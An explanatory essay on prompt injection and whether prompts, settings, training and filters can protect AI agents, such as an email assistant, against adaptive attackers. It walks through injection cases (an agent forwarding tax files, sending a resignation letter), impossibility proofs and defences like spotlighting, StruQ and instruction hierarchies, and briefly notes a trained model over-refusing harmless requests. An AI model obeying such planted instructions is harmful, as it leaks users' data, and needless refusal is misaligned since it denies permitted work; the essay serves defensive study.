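# Can prompts, settings and tuning make AI products safe against serious attackers?

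## What is being promised, and against whom?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants, document summarisers and browsers that carry out errands all contain such a model. These products read a lot of material that neither the customer nor the vendor wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared files, and some of it comes from people who want the product to misbehave. When customers ask what protects them, vendors commonly point to the instructions they give the model, its training, the filters around it and the settings an administrator can switch on. Whether these measures can replace the limits that ordinary software enforces depends on how they work, what exactly the vendor has promised and which attacker it had in mind.

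### How text turns into action

In an AI product, the prompt is all the text the model receives at one time, and the user's words may be a small part of it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how the software assembles this text. The software starts with the system prompt, in which the developer states what the product is for and what it may do. It then adds the user's request, followed by anything else the task needs, such as stored notes from earlier sessions or documents fetched during the task. Microsoft (2025) describes the same step for a user who wants a web page summarised. The software joins the text of the page to the user's request and sends the model the combined text.

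A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary software that can send a message, search a database or delete a file. The model's output names a tool and fills in the details, such as a message's recipient, subject and body, and the surrounding program carries out the call. The result goes back into the prompt, the model plans another step, and the loop continues until the task is finished. Díaz and colleagues think this loop makes security worse because every turn gives hostile text another chance to take over the plan. Memory can make the problem last longer, because if the agent stores something from a malicious document as a fact, it can steer an unrelated session weeks later.

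Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, open the user's files and send mail in the user's name. When the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the prompt contains the vendor's instructions, the request, and the full text of every unread message, including one from a stranger. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore put text in the prompt without stealing a password or exploiting a bug.

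Prompt injection is an attack in which text of this kind carries instructions that the model follows against the intent of the user or the developer. It can work because the model processes instructions and data as one run of text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser with a built-in agent, describes a hypothetical almost exactly like the case above, in which the agent starts summarising unread mail, meets a hostile message, and forwards the user's tax documents to the attacker. The post also reports a demonstration in which OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

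The email assistant is so exposed because it combines three ordinary features, which Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that users who mix such tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding this combination. The email assistant has all three features from the start, and it would be hard to sell without them.

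In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. An attacker with the email assistant's tools could send any file the user can open to any address. The attacker could also email the user's colleagues, and Microsoft points out that a phishing link sent this way would pass the standard checks for forged senders because it really comes from the user's account.

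### Injection and jailbreak

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and the difference matters when reading a vendor's assurance. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its maker's rules, while in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections target particular people, whose data is leaked or whose files are deleted. In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho contrasts a customer-service tool that someone coaxes into offensive remarks with an email assistant that obeys a hidden message and reveals confidential data.

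The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, accept that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under injection. Pillar Security is a vendor, but its complaint is fair, because vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" on product pages without specifying which attacks it covers. Willison worries that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking will dismiss it because they don't see a chatbot embarrassing its maker as their problem.

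The two attacks also call for different evidence and different defenses. A test showing that a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives a buyer very little evidence about whether it will forward the payroll file. Closing an abuser's account may work against a jailbreaker, who needs one, but a stranger who attacks by sending an email needs no account with the vendor.

### Five kinds of measure

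Microsoft's customer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists ten mitigations together, from scanning prompts to asking a human. The list is sensible, but its items work in quite different ways. Measures fall into five kinds, depending on where they act.

Instructions and marking are defenses that work within the prompt. The developer tells the model in the system prompt not to obey instructions found in emails, and may also mark untrusted text so that it stands out. Spotlighting, Microsoft's version of marking, puts markers around or throughout the untrusted text, or re-encodes it.

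Adversarial training changes the model itself by exposing it to many examples of attacks and teaching it to ignore or flag them. OpenAI did this with attacks its automated attacker found, then rolled out the retrained model to all Atlas users.

Filters are separate from the model and inspect what goes in or comes out. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into hostile and harmless, trained on known injection techniques in several languages. In the email assistant, such a filter would check the stranger's message before the assistant processed it. When the filter flags a prompt, the application still has to block it or take other defensive action.

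Limits in code restrict what the model's output can cause. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine", a program outside the model that intercepts each tool call and checks it against fixed rules. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. A rule for email might stop the agent from writing to outside addresses once it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and press send. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to leak data through images in a model's answer, Microsoft blocked that route outright and then closed related ones, including certain untrusted links.

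Settings are hard to classify because "configuration" can mean either text in the prompt or a limit on what the model can do. Nasr and colleagues recall that around the release of GPT-3.5, developers began adding a short line to the prompt saying that web browsing was disabled. Because this line was only text, attackers soon learned to override it with text of their own. By contrast, a setting in Microsoft 365 prevents Copilot from summarising files that a data-loss policy has flagged, and this limit applies whatever the model outputs.

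OpenAI's advice to Atlas users includes one of each. Users can run the agent logged out, which denies it the access a logged-in session would give it. They can also give it narrow, explicit instructions, which OpenAI says makes attacks harder without eliminating the risk. An administrator looking at a settings page may be unable to tell which kind of protection a setting provides. If the email assistant had a checkbox labelled "Do not share confidential files", ticking it might add a sentence to the system prompt, or it might remove every outside address from the mail tool. The label would fit either. Any switch with a protective name, including OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, raises the same question about what it changes in the software.

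A confirmation step can be enforced by code or left to the model. OpenAI states that its agents ask the user before consequential actions such as making a purchase or sending an email, which is compatible with either design. If the code holds every outgoing message until the user clicks, the step is a limit, though only as good as the user's attention. If the model decides when to ask, an attacker who controls the model's output may be able to skip the question.

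### The attacker who tries again

A security claim is always about resisting a particular kind of attacker, though vendors do not always specify which. In much published research, the defender simulates an attacker by running attacks that worked on earlier models against the new defence and counting the failures. Nasr and colleagues object that these static tests make a robust defence look easier to build than it is. They propose testing against the strongest attacker available, one who adapts to the design of the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power.

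A serious attacker knows the defence or can learn it, tries repeatedly, and changes the attack after each failure. He may be a government but need not be. Natanzi and Tang distinguish an adversary who sends many queries and learns from the answers from one who controls a page or an email that the product will later read, and add that a realistic attacker may combine such roles. The email assistant makes this easy, because the attacker can take out his own subscription, practise on his own inbox until something works, and send only the finished message to the victim. David C suggests that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give early warning. This is good advice, but it helps only if the attacker practises on a system the defender is watching.

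OpenAI built an automated version of this attacker to test Atlas. It proposes an attack, runs it against a simulation of the agent, and uses the record of what the agent did to revise the attack before choosing a final version. OpenAI says it trained the system by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) partly because this resembles how adaptive human attackers work. The system can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot.

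Most people who send hostile email are not very persistent, and a defence that turns them away is worth having even if it falls short of this standard. OpenAI describes its own aim partly as making attacks more difficult and costly. But the customers of a popular assistant all run much the same product, so an attack that one patient person works out may be usable by many others who would not have found it themselves. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish difficulty from security. Ciphers too rely on the attacker's lack of computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day does not offer that kind of security.

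Security engineers have long held that a vendor should not rely on keeping the design of a defence secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas notes that the reasoning also applies to security in general. Every secret is a place where the system can break, so designers should have few secrets, and ones they can easily replace. They can easily replace a key, but usually not the design of a product.

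Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computing as the principle of "open design". In a passage that Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, they add that customers benefit when protection does not depend on attackers' ignorance, because reviewers can examine it freely and a sceptical user can convince himself that it is adequate. As Petitcolas remarks, the designer only has to treat the method as public while creating it, so the vendor does not have to publish it.

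The principle applies directly to AI products. Natanzi and Tang recommend treating prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover, and never as secure storage. A vendor may decline to publish its system prompt or explain its filter, but a buyer who expects serious attackers should not rely on protection that would fail if these were published. The rule that mail may not leave the company holds up better, because an attacker who knows it can look for gaps but can't get his message out just by knowing it. Spotlighting falls in between. One version surrounds foreign text with a random marker, which somewhat resembles a key. But a good cipher protects its contents from anyone without the key, whereas a model may act on the text between the markers even if the attacker never guessed them.

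### Less likely, or impossible

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even when the system contains an unpredictable model. Instructions, marks, training and learned filters are probabilistic, limits in code are deterministic, and settings can be either, depending on how they work. Díaz and colleagues at Google likewise write that defences which rely on a model's judgement "cannot provide absolute guarantees", and they consider such defences inadequate on their own where an action is critical or irreversible.

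A low failure rate is often acceptable for accidents, but not for attacks. If a component fails at random one time in twenty, most users never notice, but an attacker will look for the case that fails and then use nothing else. This is why Willison remarked that a product that claims to catch 95% of attacks has earned a failing grade by the standards of web security.

A guarantee extends only as far as the rule behind it. If code stops the email assistant from writing to outsiders, a hostile message can still distort the summary the user reads or send a bad link to a colleague. Díaz and colleagues observe that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wanted and sometimes data theft, and a simple static rule can't easily separate the two. This is why Google and Microsoft both combine the two kinds of defence. Microsoft acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically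 remains an open research problem. OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" given the nature of prompt injection, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

A vendor of the email assistant might truthfully say that the product blocked 99% of attacks in testing. To judge this claim, a buyer has to know which attacks were tested, how many tries each attacker had, and whether the attackers knew what defenses they faced. The vendor might instead truthfully say that the product cannot send mail outside the company. The buyer then needs to know whether code enforces the rule, and whether information can leave by any other route.

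## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

Databases once had much the same weakness as the email assistant. A web page would paste whatever a visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use, and send the command to the database. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL could therefore change the command, and attackers used this method, called SQL injection, to copy or alter whole databases. David C says SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 after SQL had spread to much of the web, and is now rare because programmers adopted a proper fix. He considers it dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

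### A gap in the query

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by surname. The shop's code pastes the surname into a line of SQL:

`SELECT total FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe in the name closes the quotation early, the database treats "Brien" as part of the command, and the lookup fails. An attacker who knows SQL can exploit this by following the apostrophe with text that the database accepts as part of the command, and obtain everyone's orders.

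A parameterised query leaves a gap where the surname belongs:

`SELECT total FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this line first, and the database interprets it as a command to compare the surname column with a value still to come and return the totals. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table. O'Brien gets his orders, while a visitor who types an entire SQL command gets nothing, because no customer has that name. Nobody has to recognise the input as hostile, because the command was complete before the input arrived.

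A language model has no point at which the command is complete and everything after it is only data. In David C's example, the developer of a recruitment tool instructs the model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a request for approval in it. The model receives the instruction and the request as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), and both affect which token it predicts next.

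Before each prediction, the model weighs the earlier tokens against one another, a step called attention. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives the raw weight between two tokens as *hᵢ · hⱼ* / √*d*, where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at that stage and *d* is the length of each list. The formula has no term for who wrote either token. Spotlighting's markers are tokens too, and they help only as far as training has taught the model to follow them, whereas the gap in the SQL query keeps input separate from commands whatever the visitor types.

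Without built-in help, models do not seem to learn to tell instructions from data just by becoming more capable. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested this by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and scoring models on whether they followed it only in the first case. Across nine models, from the small Gemma-2B to GPT-4, the larger and better ones did not separate the two more reliably, and the researchers conjectured that scale alone would not solve the problem. Those models are old now, and the test treated the system prompt as instructions and the user's message as data, a method the researchers called naive.

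### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy" instead of as code injection. A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its user, who can get it to use that authority on their behalf. For example, a backup service might have permission to read every file on a company's server. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file could ask the service to copy it into his own folder, and the service would do so because it checks only its own permissions. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions instead.

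This fix works because the request identifies who made it. The email assistant acts with the user's authority, but its tool calls don't show whether the user or a stranger's message prompted them. Asking the model would not help much, because the text that prompted a call can also influence the model's answer. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Software outside the model would have to enforce this rule.

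His case is an engineer's judgement, and he writes only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Showing that prevention is impossible takes a further argument, because a model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data might still learn a perfect one. Language models have no built-in grammar either, yet they learn to write grammatically.

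### A theorem about injection

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post mainly about progress against prompt injection, treats it as settled that prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks and that other architectures seemed possible.

In their preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a proof that does address injection. It applies to models that turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by the same rule whoever wrote it. The word "send" starts out as the same numbers in the vendor's instructions and in a stranger's email. All tokens then pass through the same attention layers, with no unforgeable label attached, and the decisions that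 matter for security (whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) come out of that shared computation. An ordinary language model fits this description if nothing outside it checks those decisions.

The property they ask for is "Semantic-Faithful Control". Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning. *Y* is the model's set of probabilities for everything it might do next, and Π keeps only the part that concerns security decisions. The property then requires

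*u* ≡ *u′*  ⟹  Π*Y*(*s*‖*u*) = Π*Y*(*s*‖*u′*)

For the email assistant, this means that re-encoding a stranger's message without changing its meaning must not change the chance that the assistant sends mail.

The proof begins with the problem of telling from a token's numbers whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. At the first layer, the distributions clearly overlap because instructions and emails share words. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model family, also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

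For the deeper layers, where the numbers also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. As support, they measured a different statistical distance in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But this distance can be modest even between two groups that never overlap, so the measurement can't confirm the assumption.

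Untrusted text has to reach the computation that makes the decisions, because an assistant that ignored an email could not summarise it. Any message also has an enormous number of equivalent versions, and training can cover only some of them, so correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the computation that instructions and data share can guarantee that a model will tell them apart for every input.

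If the assumptions hold, a vendor that has only trained and tested such a model can't offer the results as proof that no wording will get through. This result is useful, but the preprint also claims that perfect prevention is impossible, which doesn't follow. It concludes in its last lines that the model treats an unseen version differently, but its argument supports only the weaker claim that training cannot certify equal treatment. Similarly, ten thousand correct sums don't prove that a calculator always adds correctly, but it may still do so, and an engineer could prove it by studying the circuit. Nobody can yet study a large language model this way, so in practice there is no guarantee, but the theorem does not show that every such model has a working attack against it.

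The property is also a poor measure of safety. A model that obeyed every hostile email, however phrased, would satisfy it perfectly. Violating it might also harm nobody, for example if a model refused requests slightly more often in French than in English.

The paper's own experiment doesn't supply the missing evidence. Two small models were tested against five known attack techniques, and both refused every time. Only the length and wording of their answers changed, which the paper concedes is not a violation under its strict definition. For real failures, it cites jailbreaks studied by Zou and colleagues, in which meaningless strings of text make a model comply with harmful requests.

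### Proofs about filters

The other formal results concern jailbreaks, or something close to them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that try to stop users from getting harmful content from a model. Its main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method that seals a message quickly but requires a set amount of computation to open it. A user seals a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model runs for long enough to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. It is realistic to assume a much faster filter, because vendors want filters that cost less to run than the model.

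A second theorem covers filters on the output. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. These proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions and show that such models exist. The researchers acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, because they designed it to solve puzzles and follow the instructions hidden inside. A stranger could hide an instruction in an email this way, but the theorem would apply only to a model built to extract and follow it. The theorem therefore contradicts a vendor's claim that a filter using little computation can protect any model, but a buyer can learn little from it about a particular product.

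In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, cannot do three things at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every outcome safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and is safe only if the score is below some limit. Along a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper changes nothing until the score reaches the limit. It can't change the prompt at the limit either, because that rewrite would suddenly differ from those of the prompts just before it. At least one prompt exactly at the limit, which is therefore not safe, reaches the model unaltered. The paper's title refers to prompt injection, but the team tested prompts that ask for unsafe content.

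Whether this matters depends on what happens at the limit, which Bhatt and colleagues accept may be harmless. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, they need further conditions on how steeply danger rises past the limit. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary filter, because a filter blocks a prompt outright and the theorem excludes such sudden changes. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt training and changes to the model's architecture, so the result has very little bearing on most of the measures that vendors sell.

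### What the proofs leave open

These proofs don't show how often attacks succeed. In the benchmark figures that Schneier on Security quotes, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Opus 5 and a 43.9% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A proof about the worst case is compatible with both figures, and Pant and colleagues say that defences are not all equally ineffective.

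Results about jailbreaks may also not apply to injection. Users are entitled to make requests, so a model facing a jailbreak has to judge each request by its content. With an injection, the origin of the text matters instead, and the software that assembles the prompt has this information because it fetched the text, such as an email, itself. An ordinary model gets no reliable record of the origin, but a designer could build one that does.

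Knowing where an instruction came from doesn't always determine whether an agent should follow it. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads of Security* that some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as those for installing a software package. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a subtler policy that would first find the instructions in the data and then decide which to follow. It treats separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

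### Models with separate channels

Pant and colleagues say their argument doesn't apply to architectures that enforce a separation between instructions and data, which they compare to a change in computer hardware. Attackers had long exploited programs by getting them to run data in memory as code. From 2003, processors could mark areas of memory where code wasn't allowed to run. This stopped some attacks, but others got around it, and programmers needed further defences. In tests so far, language models with a similar separation have also resisted some attacks but not others.

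Pant and colleagues name one such design, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), as an example of what their theorem calls for. *ASIDE* gives each token one embedding when it appears in an instruction and another when it appears in data. It groups the numbers of a data token's embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, and nothing a stranger writes can undo it. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45% to 36% on another. The model carried out planted text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the instruction embedding, so the rotation itself provided some of the protection.

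But attacks still succeeded on a design that supposedly escapes the theorem. A rotated token carries a reliable label, but it goes through the same layers as every other token, and the model still has to learn what the label means. The tests also used fixed attacks on small models in single exchanges. Shilov and colleagues, three of whom had worked on ASIDE, later applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model that uses tools, and it almost entirely lost the ability to call them.

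Their own design adjusts the model's attention heads, units that each weigh the earlier tokens separately. Every head gets a set of learned "gates" that multiply its attention to untrusted text by a factor between 0 and 1. If a head would have attended equally to the user's request and a planted instruction, a factor of 0.1 on the planted instruction leaves it with about 9% of the attention. Some heads instead learned to attend more to untrusted text, and these heads seem to help the model detect injections.

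To test the design, Shilov and colleagues trained attackers that improved by trial and error. The best succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version with specialised safety training, and 10% against the version with gates. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The fixed attacks in the same benchmark never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even when it was undefended, so ASIDE's results on fixed attacks call for some caution.

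Even with the gates, an attacker with full access to the model's internals could succeed in half the cases, using about three times as much computation. The gates also reduced the share of tasks that the Llama model completed when it was not under attack from 33.7% to 18.3% on one agent benchmark, although the share rose slightly on another. Shilov and colleagues write that no finite evaluation can establish security.

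Stricter separation is difficult because the assistant still has to read the email. Zhang and colleagues add the missing term to the attention formula, a number that depends on where the two tokens came from. It starts out strongly negative where the assistant's own tokens attend to untrusted ones. They report almost no successful attacks across four sets of tests. But their training data labels only the planted instruction as untrusted and treats the document around it as permitted. A real application can identify which emails came from outside, but not which sentences in them are hostile. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling all outside content untrusted, which would also suppress the text that the user wants summarised. They measured usefulness on 805 general requests, so it is unclear how well the model would handle such a summary.

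*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes another way to mark untrusted text outside the token sequence. An attack with full access to the model succeeded on all 50 test items without the marking, but on only one or two against a version trained to withstand attacks. Earlier versions had learned to block the attacks they were trained on but not the next ones, and the success rate against them never fell below 28%.

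Few buyers could use any of this today. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that separation by training requires the ability to train the model, which a team that rents a hosted model does not have. Such a team depends on the vendor to build the separation in. A vendor that did so could reasonably claim that attacks succeed much less often, and a fall in the success rate from 97% to 10% against an attacker who adapts is useful protection. But the published evidence would not support a promise that no email will ever make the model send a file. A guarantee that the file cannot leave would have to rest on something outside the model.

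## How do defences in the prompt, in training and in filters work?

Without changing a model's architecture, a developer can add defences to the prompt or run a filter beside the model, and a vendor can train the model further. In the earlier example, a user asks the email assistant to summarise unread messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's files.

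### Warnings and marks in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to take no instructions from emails. It works only if the model follows that sentence over the instructions in an email, and in early tests models often did not. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, about 60% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and adding a warning to the prompt made almost no difference. The warning helped more with an older OpenAI model, but many attacks still succeeded.

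Adding a few worked examples of correct behaviour to the prompt brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 5%. Hines and colleagues don't trust this result much, because they drew the examples from the same set of known attacks as the test documents. The test therefore could not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Spotlighting combines the warning with a change to the email itself. The software first transforms the stranger's text, then adds a note to the system prompt that describes the transformation and tells the model not to obey any text that carries it. There are three versions:

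- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the email.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "Lunch on Friday" becomes "Lunch^on^Friday".
- Encoding rewrites the whole message in a standard code such as base64, which turns "Lunch" into "THVuY2g=". The model has to decode the message as it reads.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and left it at 8.0% when the model answered questions about them. With encoding, the rate was 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

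Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, although it may not suit material such as program code. Encoding greatly lowered the same model's scores because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

These results come from 2023 models and variations on one simple attack. An attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task altogether, so an email assistant that wrote a good summary but also forwarded the files would have counted as resisting the attack. However, Hines and colleagues report the same trends when they counted any sign that the planted text had influenced the answer.

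They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they assume attackers have the whole system prompt, and suggest a fresh random marker for each request. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*ᵏ possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million.

Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to a stage in telephone history. Early networks carried voices and control signals on the same line, and engineers moved the control signals to frequencies that speech does not reach. This ended accidental interference, but people who could produce the right tones still made free calls. Phone companies solved this by giving control signals a separate channel.

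Many instructions in an inbox are innocent, such as a colleague's request that the user send someone a report, and an overeager assistant may act on them. Marking should reduce such accidents. It also stops people who send a well-known attack without studying the product.

Developers can also repeat the user's request after the emails, so that the model reads "summarise my unread messages" last. This assumes that later instructions carry more weight. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the assumption some support, because its tests put the planted instructions at the end of the data as the position that favours the attacker most. Repetition uses a few extra tokens each time the agent reads something new, and it raises no false alarms because it blocks nothing. But the hostile message stays in the prompt, and a model can carry out both the repeated request and the stranger's instruction.

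### What a signature adds

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) proposes using digital signatures to make marks that attackers can't forge. The application wraps each segment of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of tags recording what kind of text it is, how far to trust it, and optionally where it came from and when. It uses a private key to compute a signature from the text and these labels. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

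Before the prompt reaches the model, a separate program called a gateway checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. The stranger's email would arrive inside a fence labelled untrusted. If the stranger had written a fake "trusted" fence into the email, its signature would be invalid and the gateway would reject the prompt.

In October 2025, Peh tested the method by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews. Of 300 planted instructions, 260 succeeded without fences and none succeeded with them. Creating and checking the fences took about two milliseconds per request.

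The signatures can't explain this result, because none of the 300 attacks tried to forge a fence. The fenced prompts also had labels and security rules that told the model to obey only trusted segments, which the unfenced prompts lacked. Plain labels with the same rules might have worked equally well, but the experiment didn't test this. Peh tested forgery separately, in a single case, and the gateway rejected the prompt.

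A valid signature proves who labelled a piece of text and that nobody has changed the text or the label since. Signatures are useful when several of a company's services store and pass on documents before a model reads them. They add less to the email assistant if one program fetches the message and builds the prompt, because that program already has a record of where the message came from.

In either case, the guarantee extends only as far as the gateway. The model never checks a signature, so the defence depends on it respecting the label "untrusted", as it would with any other mark. Peh acknowledges that current models may still follow instructions in untrusted segments and expects the method to work best once vendors train models to recognise fences. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise cryptographic protection for its prompts while relying on a paragraph of instructions to make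 the model obey the labels. The method also requires key management, and rejecting the whole prompt could let a stranger stop the user from getting any summary by putting a crude forgery in an email.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Training can make a model more likely to respect labels. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, then whatever tools return. In the email assistant, the stranger's message comes from the tool that reads mail, so it ranks lowest.

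The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as it would answer the undivided request.

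When instructions conflicted, they instead trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They had a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, insert distracting instructions into the search results in existing examples of web browsing. The correct answer stayed the same as before the insertion.

This training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% compared with a version that lacked it, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. The 63% is for attempts to extract the system prompt, so it doesn't measure protection against hostile email. Wallace and colleagues also tried writing the ranking into the system prompt instead, but training worked much better. Combining the two sometimes worked slightly better than training alone.

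The main drawback was that the trained model became somewhat less helpful. It refused more harmless requests on two sets of tests, both designed by the researchers to resemble attacks. The researchers also assumed that the model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using tools. That works for summarising unread mail, but a user who says "do what Anna asks in her last message" wants the model to follow an instruction it finds there.

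Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls the instruction hierarchy "probabilistic at best" as a way of confining outside instructions.

Researchers have since refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that weights violations by severity, so overriding the platform's safety rules counts as worse than overriding a lower-ranked instruction. This may teach the model better priorities, but whether it follows them still depends on training.

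### Teaching a model to ignore commands in data

StruQ uses only two categories, prompt and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues modelled it on the parameterised query, so the developer's prompt and the email enter the system as separate inputs. The software joins them with markers that have their own reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of these markers from the email, repeating until none remain.

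Up to this point StruQ is ordinary code and works reliably. But the two inputs then become one sequence of tokens, and the model has to learn what the markers mean. The team trained it on a standard collection of instructions, data and correct answers, with about half of the examples unchanged. In many of the others, they added an unrelated instruction to the data but kept the original answer. With enough of these examples, a model learns that commands in the data field don't change the right answer.

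In tests on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, StruQ cut the highest success rate of hand-written attacks from 96% to 2%. Mistral's answer-quality score fell by about one percentage point, and Llama's did not fall. Attacks optimised by computer for each example worked much better, and the strongest kind still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama. The team concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

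A successor, SecAlign, also shows the model the wrong answer, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Let *x* be a prompt with a planted instruction, *a* the answer to the user's request, and *b* the answer to the planted instruction. Training then tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( β log [π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] − β log [π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)] )

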